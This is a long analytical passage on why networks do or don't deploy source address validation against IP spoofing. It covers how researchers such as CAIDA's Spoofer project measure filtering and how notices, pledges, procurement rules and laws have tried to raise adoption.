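Some people don't think filtering is a sacrifice. In *Anti-Spoofing, BCP 38, and the Tragedy of the Commons*, first published on an Internet Society blog in 2014 and republished by CircleID, the network engineer Andrew McConachie argued that even selfish operators should filter. He reasoned that a network pays to send attack packets and gets nothing for them, while filters cost little and get cheaper as operators replace old equipment. He added that malicious traffic is bad for business, if only because it attracts more bad actors.

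The argument about bandwidth is weak for reflection attacks because the forged queries are small. At the amplification factors CISA lists for memcached, the flood of 1.35 terabits per second against GitHub needed about 26 to 135 megabits per second of forged requests, which would add little to a large provider's bill. Brett Watson raised this objection in the comments on the article, and added that a data centre could profit from an attack if it charges customers for excess traffic.

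McConachie answered that customers would notice the charge and leave, much as a householder would act if a neighbour were stealing electricity. Watson replied that a customer who rents an unmanaged server is responsible for its security and can't expect the provider to waive the bill. McConachie then conceded that his model assumed everyone had perfect knowledge and perfect security.

McConachie also left out the risk that customers may leave a provider that filters, which Gilmore warned about. Another commenter, John Levine, had heard from people at large providers that they would be delighted to filter strictly, but that their big customers kept poor records of their own addresses and wouldn't let them. In the adoption condition, *qL* is the expected loss from such customers leaving, and it can outweigh everything else for a provider with a few large customers.

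Todd Knarr suggested that reputation would push networks to filter, because other networks would block one known for sending attacks until it had to filter or go out of business. But forged addresses conceal which network the attacks came from. A network that filters makes itself easier to blame, because attacks by its customers then carry addresses that lead back to it. McConachie's case is sound where a network can filter at little cost and has no customers who make filtering difficult, but it doesn't show that networks in general gain from filtering.

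### Selling protection to the victims

A website that wants to stop reflection attacks can't buy the filtering it needs. It would have to pay every network from which an attacker might send forged packets, and an attacker could move to any network it missed. It can instead pay a protection company to pass its traffic through a much larger network, absorb the flood and discard the attack packets. GitHub did this to end the 2018 attack.

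Cloudflare has 500 terabits per second of network capacity, about 16 times the largest attack it had disclosed by early 2026, and includes protection against such attacks in every service at no extra charge. This protection works whether or not the packets are forged, and no network has to change its behaviour. It also weakens the pressure for SAV, because the companies with the most money to spend can solve the problem for themselves.

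Robert Coelho, who has run protection services for game servers for years, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that a company now needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone to deal with the largest attacks. TCPShield, which offers free or cheap protection to more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, was hit by an attack of more than 15 terabits per second on October 8, 2025. Its upstream provider, OVH, then told TCPShield it was no longer welcome as a customer. The attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for several weeks, according to Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the company that hosts TCPShield.

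The market has also attracted extortion. In 2016 the creators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (a botnet), attacked Minecraft servers to make the owners buy protection from a service the attackers controlled.

### Attacks from genuine addresses

The largest recent attacks come from botnets and don't rely on forged addresses. One such botnet is Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai that consists mostly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders. KrebsOnSecurity put it at about 300,000 devices in October 2025, while Cloudflare (2025) estimated 1 to 4 million for the third quarter of that year and reported attacks of up to 29.7 terabits per second. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* recorded a new peak of 31.4 terabits per second, about 23 times the GitHub flood. PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and the related botnet Kimwolf.

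In *ASERT Threat Summary*, Dobbins (2025) gives two reasons why Aisuru does not forge addresses. Its software lacks the necessary privileges on the devices it infects, and most of the devices are on home broadband networks that validate source addresses by default. The second reason is evidence that partial filtering works, although the first would prevent forgery on its own. Because the addresses are genuine, a provider can match them to subscribers and find the infected devices.

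These attacks also hurt the networks they come from. Dobbins reports that several broadband providers suffered when their own customers' devices sent out more than 1 terabit per second, and that the heaviest floods of small packets made parts of large routers fail. Ferguson saw 500 gigabits per second leave Comcast's network alone and expected congestion for other users, though Comcast told KrebsOnSecurity that it could handle the traffic. McConachie's argument from self-interest fits these floods well, but it gives providers a reason to detect and suppress outgoing attacks, not to adopt SAV, which lets through packets with genuine source addresses.

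Cloudflare stopped 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The company suggests that the fall may reflect police action against Aisuru and three other botnets early in the year, but the timing fits poorly because the count first rose sixfold. New botnet variants have also appeared, and in August Mirai-type botnets sent 57 petabytes of the attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked, about a fifth of its total for the quarter.

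Forgery has not gone away either. Reflection through CLDAP grew by 580% in the second quarter of 2026 and became the third most common attack method, then collapsed in the third quarter. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year overstates the general shift from botnet floods to reflection, because the DNS attacks it counts include floods that botnets send straight to a victim's own DNS servers. Those floods alone made up 40% of attacks in the second quarter. Attackers also combine the two methods. In a few of the attacks involving Aisuru and similar botnets, Dobbins found reflected traffic that the botnets could not have produced. The attackers had apparently hired other services to add it.

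## The Spoofer project and other attempts to measure filtering

Public records show whether a network has signed its routes, but no such record exists for outbound SAV. A filter acts only when a machine inside the network sends a packet with a false source address. An outsider normally can't make a machine do this, and can't trace forged packets back to the network that let them out. Luckie and colleagues conclude that no one can audit a network's SAV from outside. Every estimate of how many networks filter therefore depends heavily on how the researchers got around this problem.

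### Testing from inside

CAIDA's Spoofer project asks volunteers to run a program called the Spoofer client on a computer inside the network being tested. The client gets a list of tests from the project's server, then sends packets with various false source addresses to the project's receiving machines around the world. If these packets arrive, the network has let forged packets out. The client also sends packets with its real address, which helps distinguish a filter from a faulty connection.

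The client also tests how fine the filter is by forging the address next to its own, then working outwards through larger and larger blocks. If only the nearest addresses get through, the filter stops a customer from forging distant addresses but not a neighbour's.

To locate the filter, the client uses a counter in the packet header that each router reduces by one. When the counter reaches zero, the router discards the packet and sends an error message to the source address. The client puts the address of the project's server in the source field and sends packets that expire after one router, two routers and so on. The last router to send an error shows how far the forged packets got.

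The server can also test inbound SAV by sending the client a packet that appears to come from another machine on the client's network. CAIDA added this test partly to give network staff a reason to take part, since it reveals a weakness in their defences. CAIDA keeps the inbound results private and publishes the outbound ones with part of each address hidden. Publication could help attackers find networks to use, but after consulting security groups, CAIDA judged that attackers can already find them easily, while defenders are "essentially blind".

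### From 2005 to the automatic client

Robert Beverly, a network researcher, ran the Spoofer project from 2005 to 2015. Somebody had to download the program and run it with administrator rights for each test, so participation was low and uneven. The project received 1,057 tests in the first week of May 2006 because the technology site Slashdot had encouraged its readers to run the program.

CAIDA took over the Spoofer project in 2015 and released a new client in May 2016. The client runs in the background, tests each new network that a laptop joins, and repeats the test at most once a week. The project collected about 23,000 test sessions in the 11 years before the release, or 174 a month, and more than 414,000 in the 39 months after it, or about 10,600 a month. Luckie told network operators in *Spoofer Project* (2017) that tests were coming in from 400 to 500 addresses a day.

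By August 2019 the project had tested 6,938 autonomous systems using IPv4, the older address format, or 10.6% of those on the internet. For the newer format, IPv6, it had tested 980, or 6.3%. Phones can't add to the total, because Android and iOS don't let apps forge source addresses. RIPE, the European address registry, has a large set of measurement devices in volunteers' homes and offices, but CAIDA understands that RIPE's management refused to let the devices run the Spoofer client.

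### What the volunteers' tests show

In the year to August 2019, Luckie and colleagues received IPv4 tests from 2,783 autonomous systems. Forged packets got out of at least one address block in 25.2% of those systems, but out of only 7.3% of the tested blocks of 256 addresses. An autonomous system counts as a failure if even one block is open, so the often-quoted "quarter of networks" doesn't mean that people can spoof from a quarter of the internet.

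Both figures also include tests from behind home routers that use network address translation (NAT), which lets several devices share one public address. If the router overwrites the forged address, the test can't show whether the provider filters forged traffic. Excluding the tests from behind NAT raises the failure rate to 14.9% of blocks and 30.5% of autonomous systems.

The table compares these results with those from the Slashdot week and with the November 2026 version of CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* page, which gives running totals for the past year. The 2026 percentages are calculated from the counts on that page.

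| Share that let forged packets out | May 2006 (one week) | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 blocks, without NAT | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| IPv4 autonomous systems, without NAT | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| IPv4 autonomous systems, all tests | – | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| IPv6 blocks | – | 12.3% | 16.9% |
| IPv6 autonomous systems | – | 32.1% | 29.0% |

Luckie and colleagues concluded from the first two columns that filtering had not measurably increased in over a decade. Between 2006 and 2019, the failure rate fell for blocks and rose for autonomous systems. The rise could be due to longer testing, because a year of tests is more likely than a single week to find the one open block in a large network. The project's estimate in an article for the Internet Society (2013) was also about 25% of autonomous systems.

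Luckie and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how long a tested address range had been in the global routing table and whether it allowed spoofing. If new equipment or better training had been spreading SAV, we might expect recently announced ranges to allow spoofing less often.

Filtering has spread slowly at best since 2019. The share of autonomous systems with a gap has fallen by three to five percentage points, which may be a real improvement, but the share of IPv4 blocks with gaps has hardly moved and the share of IPv6 blocks has risen. CAIDA's page also counts only the latest test from each address, so a gap drops out of the count once an operator has closed it and someone has tested again.

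The inbound results were worse. In the year to August 2019, 67.0% of IPv4 autonomous systems and 74.2% of IPv6 ones had at least one address block that accepted packets from outside with forged internal source addresses. Incentives alone don't easily explain this, because inbound SAV protects the network that performs it. Operators may not know about the threat or may think it minor, and a private benefit evidently isn't enough to make them filter if they don't notice it. Some outbound filtering also comes built into access equipment, such as cable systems, so operators don't have to weigh its benefits.

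### Who volunteers

People who install Spoofer are probably more interested in security than most. Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Closed Resolver Project* that operators who don't filter, or have never heard of the problem, are less likely to run it. If so, the true failure rate is higher than the rate Spoofer measures.

The volunteers are also unevenly spread across countries. Between May 2016 and August 2019, a quarter of the autonomous systems tested were in the United States and almost a tenth were in Brazil. Forged packets got out of 55.1% of those in Brazil and 27.6% of those in the United States, so the overall figure depends on how many volunteers each country supplies. Although the client runs tests automatically, 32% of autonomous systems had results from only one week of that period, perhaps because someone passed through with a laptop or removed the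 program after one test.

Luckie and colleagues checked how representative the data were by trying to predict new results from old ones. For each month, they built a model from all earlier tests and used it to predict whether clients at addresses not yet tested could spoof. The model was right more than 90% of the time, but most clients can't spoof, so a model that always predicted "blocked" would also score well. A better measure is the share of successful spoofers that the model identified, which rose from around 20% in May 2016 to 50–70% for IPv4 and more than 80% for IPv6 by August 2019.

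This shows that the project had learned a good deal about the networks its volunteers use. The new tests came from volunteers too, so we can't tell from them whether those networks resemble the rest.

A 2017 experiment with paid testers is better evidence of whether relying on volunteers distorts Spoofer's results. Qasim Lone and colleagues spent about €2,000 on five crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online tasks for money, and obtained 1,519 Spoofer tests from 784 autonomous systems in 91 countries. Spoofer had no earlier tests from 342 of these systems. According to Luckie and colleagues, the paid testers could spoof about as often as the volunteers, so the volunteers' presumed interest in security doesn't seem to distort the results much. Neither group can test a network that has no volunteers or paid testers on it, such as one that contains only a small company's servers.

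### Relying on faulty equipment

Researchers can test a network remotely if a device inside it mistakenly sends forged packets for them. In 2019, Lone and colleagues scanned for faulty home routers that do this when forwarding a researcher's DNS query to an outside resolver. If the resolver answers, the network did not filter out the forged packet.

The method works without volunteers, and Korczyński and colleagues report that an early scan found 2,692 autonomous systems with no outbound SAV. But it can't confirm that a network filters, because a missing answer could mean either that a filter stopped the query or that the network has no faulty device.

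*Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, an IETF draft by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes an improved version. The underlying fault is misconfigured address translation, in which a device changes a packet's destination address but not its source address. The fault affects traffic other than DNS, so researchers can find more of these devices. They can also vary the source address and the expiry counter, as the Spoofer client does, to see where a filter sits and which addresses it lets through. This reveals some networks that filter, but only among those with a faulty device.

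Another method uses routing loops. A researcher sends a packet to an unused address in a customer's range, and the customer's misconfigured router returns it to the provider. The packet now arrives from the customer with the researcher's source address, so the provider should drop it. If the provider sends it back to the customer instead, the packet loops between them, and the loop shows up in a traceroute, a list of the routers that a packet passes. Korczyński and colleagues report that this method found 703 autonomous systems that lacked this filtering. Again, the absence of a loop doesn't prove that a provider filters.

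Researchers can also watch real traffic at an internet exchange, a site where many networks connect to one another. One team compared the source addresses of packets at a large exchange with the addresses that each of its more than 700 members could be expected to send. By the most conservative count, 393 networks sent invalid packets. Working out which addresses to expect is hard for the same reasons that filtering is hard, and the exchange has to agree to share its data. A network may also look clean only because nobody there was forging packets at the time. A second team found at most 40 megabits per second of spoofed traffic over five weeks at a medium-sized exchange, which is still enough to start a large reflection attack.

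Anghel, Lone and colleagues (2025), in *Martians Among Us*, searched traceroutes from one day of each month from 2017 to 2023 for private addresses, which are meant only for use inside a network. If a router had replied from a private address, some network had carried a packet that it should have dropped. Such replies appeared in 19.7% of the traceroutes and implicated 14,463 autonomous systems, more than twice as many as Spoofer had tested by 2019.

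However, Spoofer's tests had marked 62.67% of the implicated systems that appeared in both datasets as not spoofable. The two results are compatible, because a network can stop its own customers from forging addresses and still forward packets with invalid source addresses from its neighbours. The traceroute method can also misidentify the network at fault, because the reply may return by a different route from the one the traceroute shows. Only 269 systems appeared in all 84 months.

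### The Closed Resolver Project

Inbound SAV is much easier to test remotely, because the researcher can send the forged packets from outside. Korczyński and colleagues tested almost the whole IPv4 internet this way in March 2020. They relied on DNS resolvers, most of which are "closed", meaning they answer only machines on their own network.

The researchers sent a query to every address, using the next address along as the false source. If the packet got in and reached a resolver, the resolver treated it as a query from a neighbour and looked up the answer. Each query was for a different name under a domain that the researchers controlled, so the resolver, or another one working for it, had to contact their server. The name included the target's address, so the researchers could tell whose network had let the packet in.

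They then sent each target the same kind of query from their real address. If a resolver answered this query but not the forged one, they inferred that a filter had stopped the forgery. This comparison works only for open resolvers, since a closed one doesn't answer queries from outsiders. It also doesn't show whether the filter was in the tested network or in another one along the way. The researchers could send the forged queries only from a network without outbound SAV.

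The scan found missing inbound SAV in 32,755 autonomous systems, or 48.9% of all those on the internet. It could assess only a little over 55% of all autonomous systems, and nearly nine-tenths of those it assessed had at least one gap. Nine operators asked to be left out of future scans, which removed 29 million addresses.

Other techniques don't need a resolver. Some servers number the packets they send in sequence, so a researcher can request a packet, send the server a burst of forged ones, and request another. If the numbering has jumped, the forged packets got in and the server replied to them. *Grey Rhino Warning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used router error messages to test IPv6 and found no inbound SAV in 61.4% of 7,269 autonomous systems. It lists three earlier studies, each with a different method, that put the share with missing or incomplete inbound SAV between 67% and 70%.

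Researchers can test inbound SAV across about half of the internet, and their results agree fairly well. For outbound SAV, they have direct evidence from a few thousand networks a year.

### Why one study found that four in five networks don't filter

In February 2025, Wang and colleagues combined client tests with remote ones and reported far less filtering than Spoofer had. Of 2,764 IPv4 autonomous systems, 14.8% filtered outgoing packets in every test and 79.6% filtered them in none. The team repeated the measurements in January 2026 for a revised draft, *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

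| Outbound SAV | February 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 autonomous systems tested | 2,764 | 2,648 |
| Filtered in every test | 14.8% | 11.0% |
| Filtered in some tests | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Filtered in no test | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| IPv6 autonomous systems tested | 444 | 481 |
| Filtered in every test | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Filtered in some tests | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Filtered in no test | 18.2% | 12.9% |

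The IPv4 figures don't contradict Spoofer's one in four, because the remote methods add mostly failures to the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,500 of 10,000 networks don't filter. Volunteers test 600 at random and find 150 failures, which gives the correct rate of 25%. A remote scan then identifies 2,000 more networks that don't filter and none that do. Pooling the results gives 2,150 failures among 2,600 networks, or 83%, although the true rate is 25%.

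The IPv6 rows support this explanation. The remote outbound methods don't work for IPv6, so those figures come only from clients, and most of the networks passed. The pass rates of 80% for IPv6 and 11% for IPv4 can't both be right if networks behave as Luckie and colleagues found. In their data, when a client's forged IPv6 packets were blocked, there was a 90% chance that its forged IPv4 packets were blocked too. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the difference may come from the coverage of the methods.

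The sample is also skewed geographically. Brazil and India supplied about half of the IPv4 blocks tested for outbound SAV in January 2026, and the United States about 5%. The draft warns against ranking countries by its figures.

For the same reasons, the fall from 14.8% to 11.0% isn't good evidence that filtering declined. The number of networks that passed every test dropped from 409 to 290, while the number that failed every test rose slightly. This could happen just because fewer volunteers took part. The draft doesn't give separate totals for each method. It expired in September 2026 and was never an IETF standard.

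Spoofer's figure is a better estimate of how common the problem is, while the remote scans are better for finding particular networks that need to fix it. Counts of AI agents that identify themselves will have the opposite bias, because a website can verify a signed request but may never notice an undeclared agent.

### Who pays for the measurements

Spoofer had no dedicated funding in its first ten years. The US Department of Homeland Security began paying CAIDA to run it in August 2015. The department's last contract ran from September 2018 to September 2020, according to CAIDA's *ASPIRE* page. The project's website now carries a notice that funding "has lapsed", and CAIDA asks the public for donations to keep it running.

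The tests and monthly reports have continued all the same. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists 26 autonomous systems in the United States and Canada that let forged packets out that month. One of them, the large carrier Level 3, first appeared in the data in March 2016. The report also lists six networks that seemed to have fixed a problem. ColoCrossing, a hosting company, is on both lists because it let out another forged packet on March 20, a day after its recorded fix. A single test can't show that a whole network is filtering, so the project has to keep testing, which requires continued funding.

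Measurement has much the same incentive problem as SAV. An operator can use the client to check its own network, but gains little by paying for tests of other networks. Luckie and colleagues argue that any regulator, insurer, government buyer or connecting network that wanted to require SAV would first need a way to verify that a network had deployed it.

Testing need not be expensive. In 2017, paying crowdworkers to run tests cost less than €3 in platform fees for each autonomous system they reached. At that rate, testing all 80,000 systems once would cost about €200,000, although crowdworkers couldn't reach most of them and the figure excludes staff and servers. A Chinese project, KI3, began testing outbound SAV in 2024 and also recruits through crowdsourcing platforms, so measurement no longer depends on Spoofer alone.

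Research on internet measurement still receives funding. In its annual report for 2025, CAIDA (2026) lists five newly funded projects, including one to collect data on malicious traffic. In June 2026, CAIDA was still waiting for a decision on its proposal to build a shared platform for active measurement.

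## Notices, pledges and rules meant to make networks filter

When a test shows that a network lets forged packets out, the easiest response is to tell its operator. Some operators wrongly believe they already filter, so a message might be all they need.

### Private emails and public lists

Between February 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed a Spoofer test. A team member sent each one by hand, under a real name, usually to the network's published address for abuse reports. Hardly anyone replied. The emails went out in four main bursts, and no burst of fixes followed any of them. When the team stopped emailing, the number of fixes didn't fall.

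The researchers inferred that a network had been fixed when forged packets got out in one test but not in later tests from the same place. They counted 587 fixes between May 2016 and August 2019. Of these, 35% came within a week of the first test in which forged packets got out, which suggests that the operators were using the client to check their own work.

The emails may have done more for inbound SAV. Inbound fixes fell to one a month once the emails stopped, which makes sense if operators respond to threats to their own networks. But there were only 87 inbound fixes, and a new burst unrelated to the project began in April 2019.

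In April 2018 CAIDA started sending its monthly reports, which name the networks that failed, to the public mailing lists of network operators' groups. By August 2019 the reports were going to 20 groups covering 62 countries, translated where necessary. Fixes rose from 10.6 a month before the reports to 21.5 a month afterwards, and Luckie and colleagues inferred that public notices work better than private ones.

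The doubling overstates the effect, because more networks were failing the test. In Brazil, 67 autonomous systems failed in the year before the reports and 14 fixed the problem. In the year after, 168 failed and 52 fixed it, so the share that fixed it rose from 21% to 31%. In the United States, the share rose from 16% (21 of 132) to 24% (35 of 147). Both shares grew by about half. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the two combined are.

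At the same time, NIC.br, Brazil's internet registry, was also running security courses for network operators. In September 2018 the Spoofer client gained a test that finds some failures hidden behind home routers, so the project could observe more failures being fixed.

Naming networks in public may also have led some volunteers to withhold their test results. The share of tests with restricted results grew from 5.2% in June 2017 to 10.9% in May 2019, and Luckie and colleagues note that the growth coincided with the start of the public reports.

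By August 2019 the project had seen fixes in 352 blocks of 256 IPv4 addresses and no sign of a fix in 4,480. The 4,480 figure may be too high, because more than half of those blocks had failed only one test, and operators could have fixed some without a retest. Of the 2,030 blocks that had failed more than once, 21% had stayed open for at least six months.

### A trial with a control group

Researchers need to choose recipients at random to find out whether notices cause fixes. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of SAV notices. Matthew Luckie, who had led the Spoofer analysis, co-wrote the paper.

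The researchers scanned for faulty DNS equipment and found 2,320 operators in 118 countries whose networks let forged packets out. They put 345 in a control group that received nothing. They prepared a notice for the other 1,975, with a link to the evidence and instructions for fixing the problem.

The researchers emailed notices to some operators directly. For others, they asked the national computer emergency response team (CERT), which warns organisations about security problems, to pass the notice on. They named another group of operators on operators' mailing lists, alongside Spoofer's monthly report. In Brazil, NIC.br filled the CERT's role and sent the notices in Portuguese.

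Some of the direct emails and CERT notices also included a short appeal. One version told operators that 75% of networks already filter and invited them to join the majority. Another told them that they were suffering fewer attacks because other networks filtered and asked them to "return the favor".

The first notices went out on October 8, 2020, and operators who had not yet fixed the problem got a reminder on December 8. The researchers kept scanning until the end of February 2021 and counted an operator as having fixed the problem if none of its networks still appeared in the scans. The table combines the results for direct emails and CERT notices. A risk ratio of 1 means operators in the group were as likely to show a fix as those in the control group.

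| Group | Operators | Apparent fixes | Share | Risk ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no notice | 345 | 112 | 32.5% | – |
| Plain notice | 637 | 206 | 32.3% | 0.99 (0.82–1.20) |
| Notice with appeal to return the favour | 539 | 175 | 32.5% | 1.00 (0.82–1.22) |
| Notice with appeal to join the majority | 472 | 150 | 31.8% | 0.97 (0.80–1.19) |

Operators in the control group, who received no notice, were just as likely to show a fix. Without that group, the researchers might have credited these notices with 531 fixes. This result weakens the case for Spoofer's public reports, which rests on comparing fixes before and after the reports began. Networks evidently get fixed for other reasons too, such as new routers or a talk at a conference, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those from the effect of the reports.

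Many of the apparent fixes were probably not real, because a network also drops out of the scans when somebody switches off or repairs the faulty device, even if the network still doesn't filter. But Spoofer's more reliable tests did show fixes at 22 of the autonomous systems in the trial, including five in the control group.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair because vanished devices affect every group about equally, but these devices still make the trial less sensitive. Suppose that 28 of the 32.5 percentage points in the control group came from vanished devices and only 4.5 from real fixes. A notice that increased real fixes by half would then raise the total to about 34.8%, a risk ratio of 1.07, which is well within the ranges in the table. The trial therefore rules out large effects on the number of apparent fixes, but it could have missed an effect of the size that Luckie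 and colleagues reported.

### One positive result among twelve

The mailing lists worked best. In Brazil, operators named on the list made 10% more fixes than the control group (p = 0.049). If the list had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20.

But the researchers compared 12 groups, five in Brazil and seven elsewhere, with a control group. If the notices had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The trial also produced a similarly strong result in the opposite direction, since operators outside Brazil whose CERT received the appeal to join the majority were slower to show a fix than the control group (*p* = 0.043). Lone and colleagues attribute this to differences between the samples, and they don't regard the Brazilian result as sufficient evidence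 either.

They are right that it's weak, but public lists may still have a modest effect. Outside Brazil, operators named on the lists showed 5% more fixes than the control group. In a regression covering all countries, their rate of fixing was about 25% higher, with a 95% range from 2% lower to 62% higher. Mailing lists had also looked like the most effective channel in Spoofer's data. A larger trial of lists alone, with Spoofer tests to confirm the fixes, could settle whether they have an effect.

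In the same regression, fixes came faster in smaller networks and in stubs, which carry no traffic for other networks. Lone and colleagues attribute this to simpler networks being easier to filter. The pattern may be partly an artefact, because a small network probably has fewer faulty devices and so drops out of the scans more easily. They also overstate the effect of size. They report that a 10% larger network was 5.8% less likely to deploy SAV, but their coefficient gives that difference for a network 2.7 times as large.

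### What operators said about the notices

After the trial, 32 operators answered a survey. Two-thirds said they were responsible for SAV, so the notices had mostly reached the right people, but 90% said they had already known their network lacked it.

When asked why they had not filtered, 30% of the operators who responded said they lacked the technical knowledge, and 30% said they lacked the time. Another 18% were worried about outages or slower service. Only 12% gave a technical reason, such as having several providers. This fits the evidence from single-provider networks that technical difficulty isn't the main obstacle. About 42% planned to deploy SAV at some point, and a third had no plan to. One operator replied to the notice by email that he would deploy SAV after RPKI, which protects a network's own addresses.

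The survey is weak evidence because fewer than 2% of the operators responded and their answers were inconsistent. Although 90% said they knew their network lacked SAV, 26% said they filtered throughout it, and 20% said they didn't know what SAV was.

Warnings have worked better when ignoring them had consequences. Lone and colleagues cite a study of websites that violated the EU's data protection law, in which 76.3% of those notified by paper letter complied, compared with 33.9% of those notified by email. They attribute the higher compliance partly to the legal consequences. In another study they cite, internet providers restricted the connections of customers whose devices attackers could use against other people. About 87% of these customers fixed the problem, although it didn't threaten them and they could easily lift the restriction without fixing anything. Operators who ignore a notice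 about SAV face no such inconvenience.

### The MANRS pledge

The Internet Society launched Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. Member networks publicly commit to a set of security practices. Among these, source address validation (SAV) is recommended but optional. Under the MANRS guide, filtering should at least stop customers from forging other organisations' addresses. Ideally, the provider checks each customer, which also helps it avoid some hard-to-trace faults.

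MANRS asks applicants for the result of a Spoofer test, and members do well on the tests they probably ran themselves. Luckie and colleagues found that in the year to August 2019, forged packets got out of 11% of the 99 member networks tested without interference from a home router or similar device. Tests with such a device present more likely came from visitors, and in those, forged packets got out of 25% of 108 member networks, slightly more than for networks in general.

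Claffy and Luckie (2020) repeated the comparison a year later in *Augment Spoofer Project to Improve Remediation Efforts (ASPIRE)* and found that members now did better. Membership had more than doubled, from 205 to 467 organisations, but the share that committed to SAV had dropped from 78% to 60%. The table adds two later comparisons by Wang and colleagues. The percentages for 2025 and January 2026 combine full and partial filtering.

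| Period | Measure | MANRS members | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to August 2019 | Let forged packets out | 25.0% | 22.0% (all networks) |
| Year to August 2020 | Let forged packets out | 13.3% | 22.4% (all networks) |
| February 2025 | Filtered in at least some tests | 29.1% | 19.6% (non-members) |
| January 2026 | Filtered in at least some tests | 48.1% | 13.7% (non-members) |

Members now appear to filter more than other networks, but this doesn't show that the pledge made them do it. An operator that already filters can sign without doing any more filtering, and one whose staff care about security is more likely both to sign and to filter. Wang and colleagues say in their 2026 draft that their analysis doesn't establish causality. Measuring the pledge's effect would require testing the same networks before and after they joined.

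Wang and colleagues' data collection probably also widens the gap. Members have a reason to run the Spoofer client, while many non-members are in the data only because of the remote scans, which add mostly failures. The 2026 comparison covers 3,433 networks, but the draft's main results for outbound SAV cover at most 3,129, and the draft doesn't explain the difference.

Even if the MANRS pledge does make members filter, few networks have joined. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that only 1.6% of autonomous systems took part.

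### Wording in research grants

From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation asked universities to consider SAV when they applied for money to improve their campus networks. In its calls for proposals, it asked them to explain how they might stop spoofing through "potential adoption of BCP 38" and suggested that they test their networks with the Spoofer client.

Luckie and colleagues looked at the 22 awards made in 2014 and 2016. Only four winners ran the client between the call and the deadline, and three of the 22 still let forged packets out in August 2019. They compared these winners with ten institutions that had won political science grants instead. Two of the ten ran the client in the same period, and none showed evidence of spoofing.

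The researchers concluded that tying SAV to funding had no observable effect. The samples are too small to support a stronger conclusion, since a difference between three in 22 and none in ten could easily be chance. The calls also tied funding to SAV only weakly. An applicant could comply by discussing "potential adoption", and nothing suggests that anyone lost a grant over it. A funder that withheld payment until a network passed an SAV test might get a different result.

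### Procurement rules and voluntary codes

Governments buy a great deal of network service and could refuse to buy from providers that don't filter. Luckie and colleagues relay one second-hand anecdote that the US government came close to requiring SAV in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The requirement stayed in the draft until officials asked the industry for comments, when cloud providers called it "too hard to implement" and wanted it removed. Luckie and colleagues found this disturbing because many cloud providers also sell protection against the attacks that SAV would prevent.

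A voluntary code met similar resistance. In 2012 an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, drew up guidelines for internet providers on dealing with botnets. Providers then refused the FCC's request to state publicly whether they would comply, so nobody could assess whether the guidelines worked.

In 2015 the US government ordered all federal websites to offer encrypted connections, which Luckie and colleagues count as a success. But anyone can check whether a website offers encryption by visiting it, whereas checking for SAV requires a test from inside the network. The payment card industry already requires inbound SAV from businesses that handle card data, yet inbound filtering is even rarer than outbound. FCC transparency rules may already require US providers to disclose whether they filter, and Luckie and colleagues suspect that the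 problem there is a lack of enforcement.

Claffy and Luckie also asked companies that rate other firms' security risks, including BitSight and FICO, whether they would use Spoofer's data. Insurers could then have charged networks more for failing to filter. Every company that responded said there was too little demand to justify the investment unless regulation created more.

### Liability

If operators had to pay for the damage that forged packets from their networks cause, the penalty *p* in the adoption condition would no longer be close to zero. Luckie and colleagues think that even the threat of lawsuits might be enough, but they see two obstacles in the United States: a victim would have to prove which network the packets came from and what economic harm they did, and the law generally presumes that a network isn't responsible for traffic that merely passes through it.

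Forged addresses make it especially hard to prove where packets came from, and harm can also be hard to prove. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link over the poor security of its home routers, a judge found that the agency had not shown enough harm to consumers.

A regulator could avoid having to trace attacks by penalising networks that fail a filtering test, whether or not anyone has used them for an attack. It would then need regular tests from inside each network.

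Other networks could also penalize those that don't filter by refusing to connect to them. Lone and colleagues point to the Portuguese company Bitcanal, which repeatedly announced other people's addresses as its own until its providers cut it off in 2018. But false announcements show up in public routing data, so Bitcanal's providers could see what it was doing. Providers can sometimes detect forged packets arriving from a customer, but they have to look for them, and if they disconnect the customer they lose its revenue.

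### National laws

In February 2014 a participant on the NANOG mailing list proposed a law that would require internet providers to filter, with audits and personal liability for their directors. He argued that a law would put the costs of every provider in the country on an equal footing. In reply, randy (2014) asked whether he had set up filtering at the provider where he worked as an engineer.

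The argument about costs is sound. Gilmore warned that a provider that filters alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and a national law removes much of that risk. But the law can't stop attackers from moving to hosts in other countries, so most of the benefit still goes to people elsewhere. A country would gain more directly if forged packets from its own networks were attacking its own websites. In the NANOG thread *How can the IP spoofing problem be solved within a country?*, an engineer from Türkiye asked for a national plan and wrote that providers and data centres there had "completely lost hope" of resolving the problem.

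Swiss internet providers have a legal duty that may extend to SAV. BAKOM, the Swiss communications regulator, states in its notice *Secure internet access* that providers of fixed and mobile internet access must secure their customers' access against attacks. BAKOM's technical rules list BCP 38 and the follow-up by Baker and Savola among their references. According to research cited by Lone and colleagues, Albania and the Philippines treat failure to correct security flaws as an offence, though this rule isn't specific to SAV.

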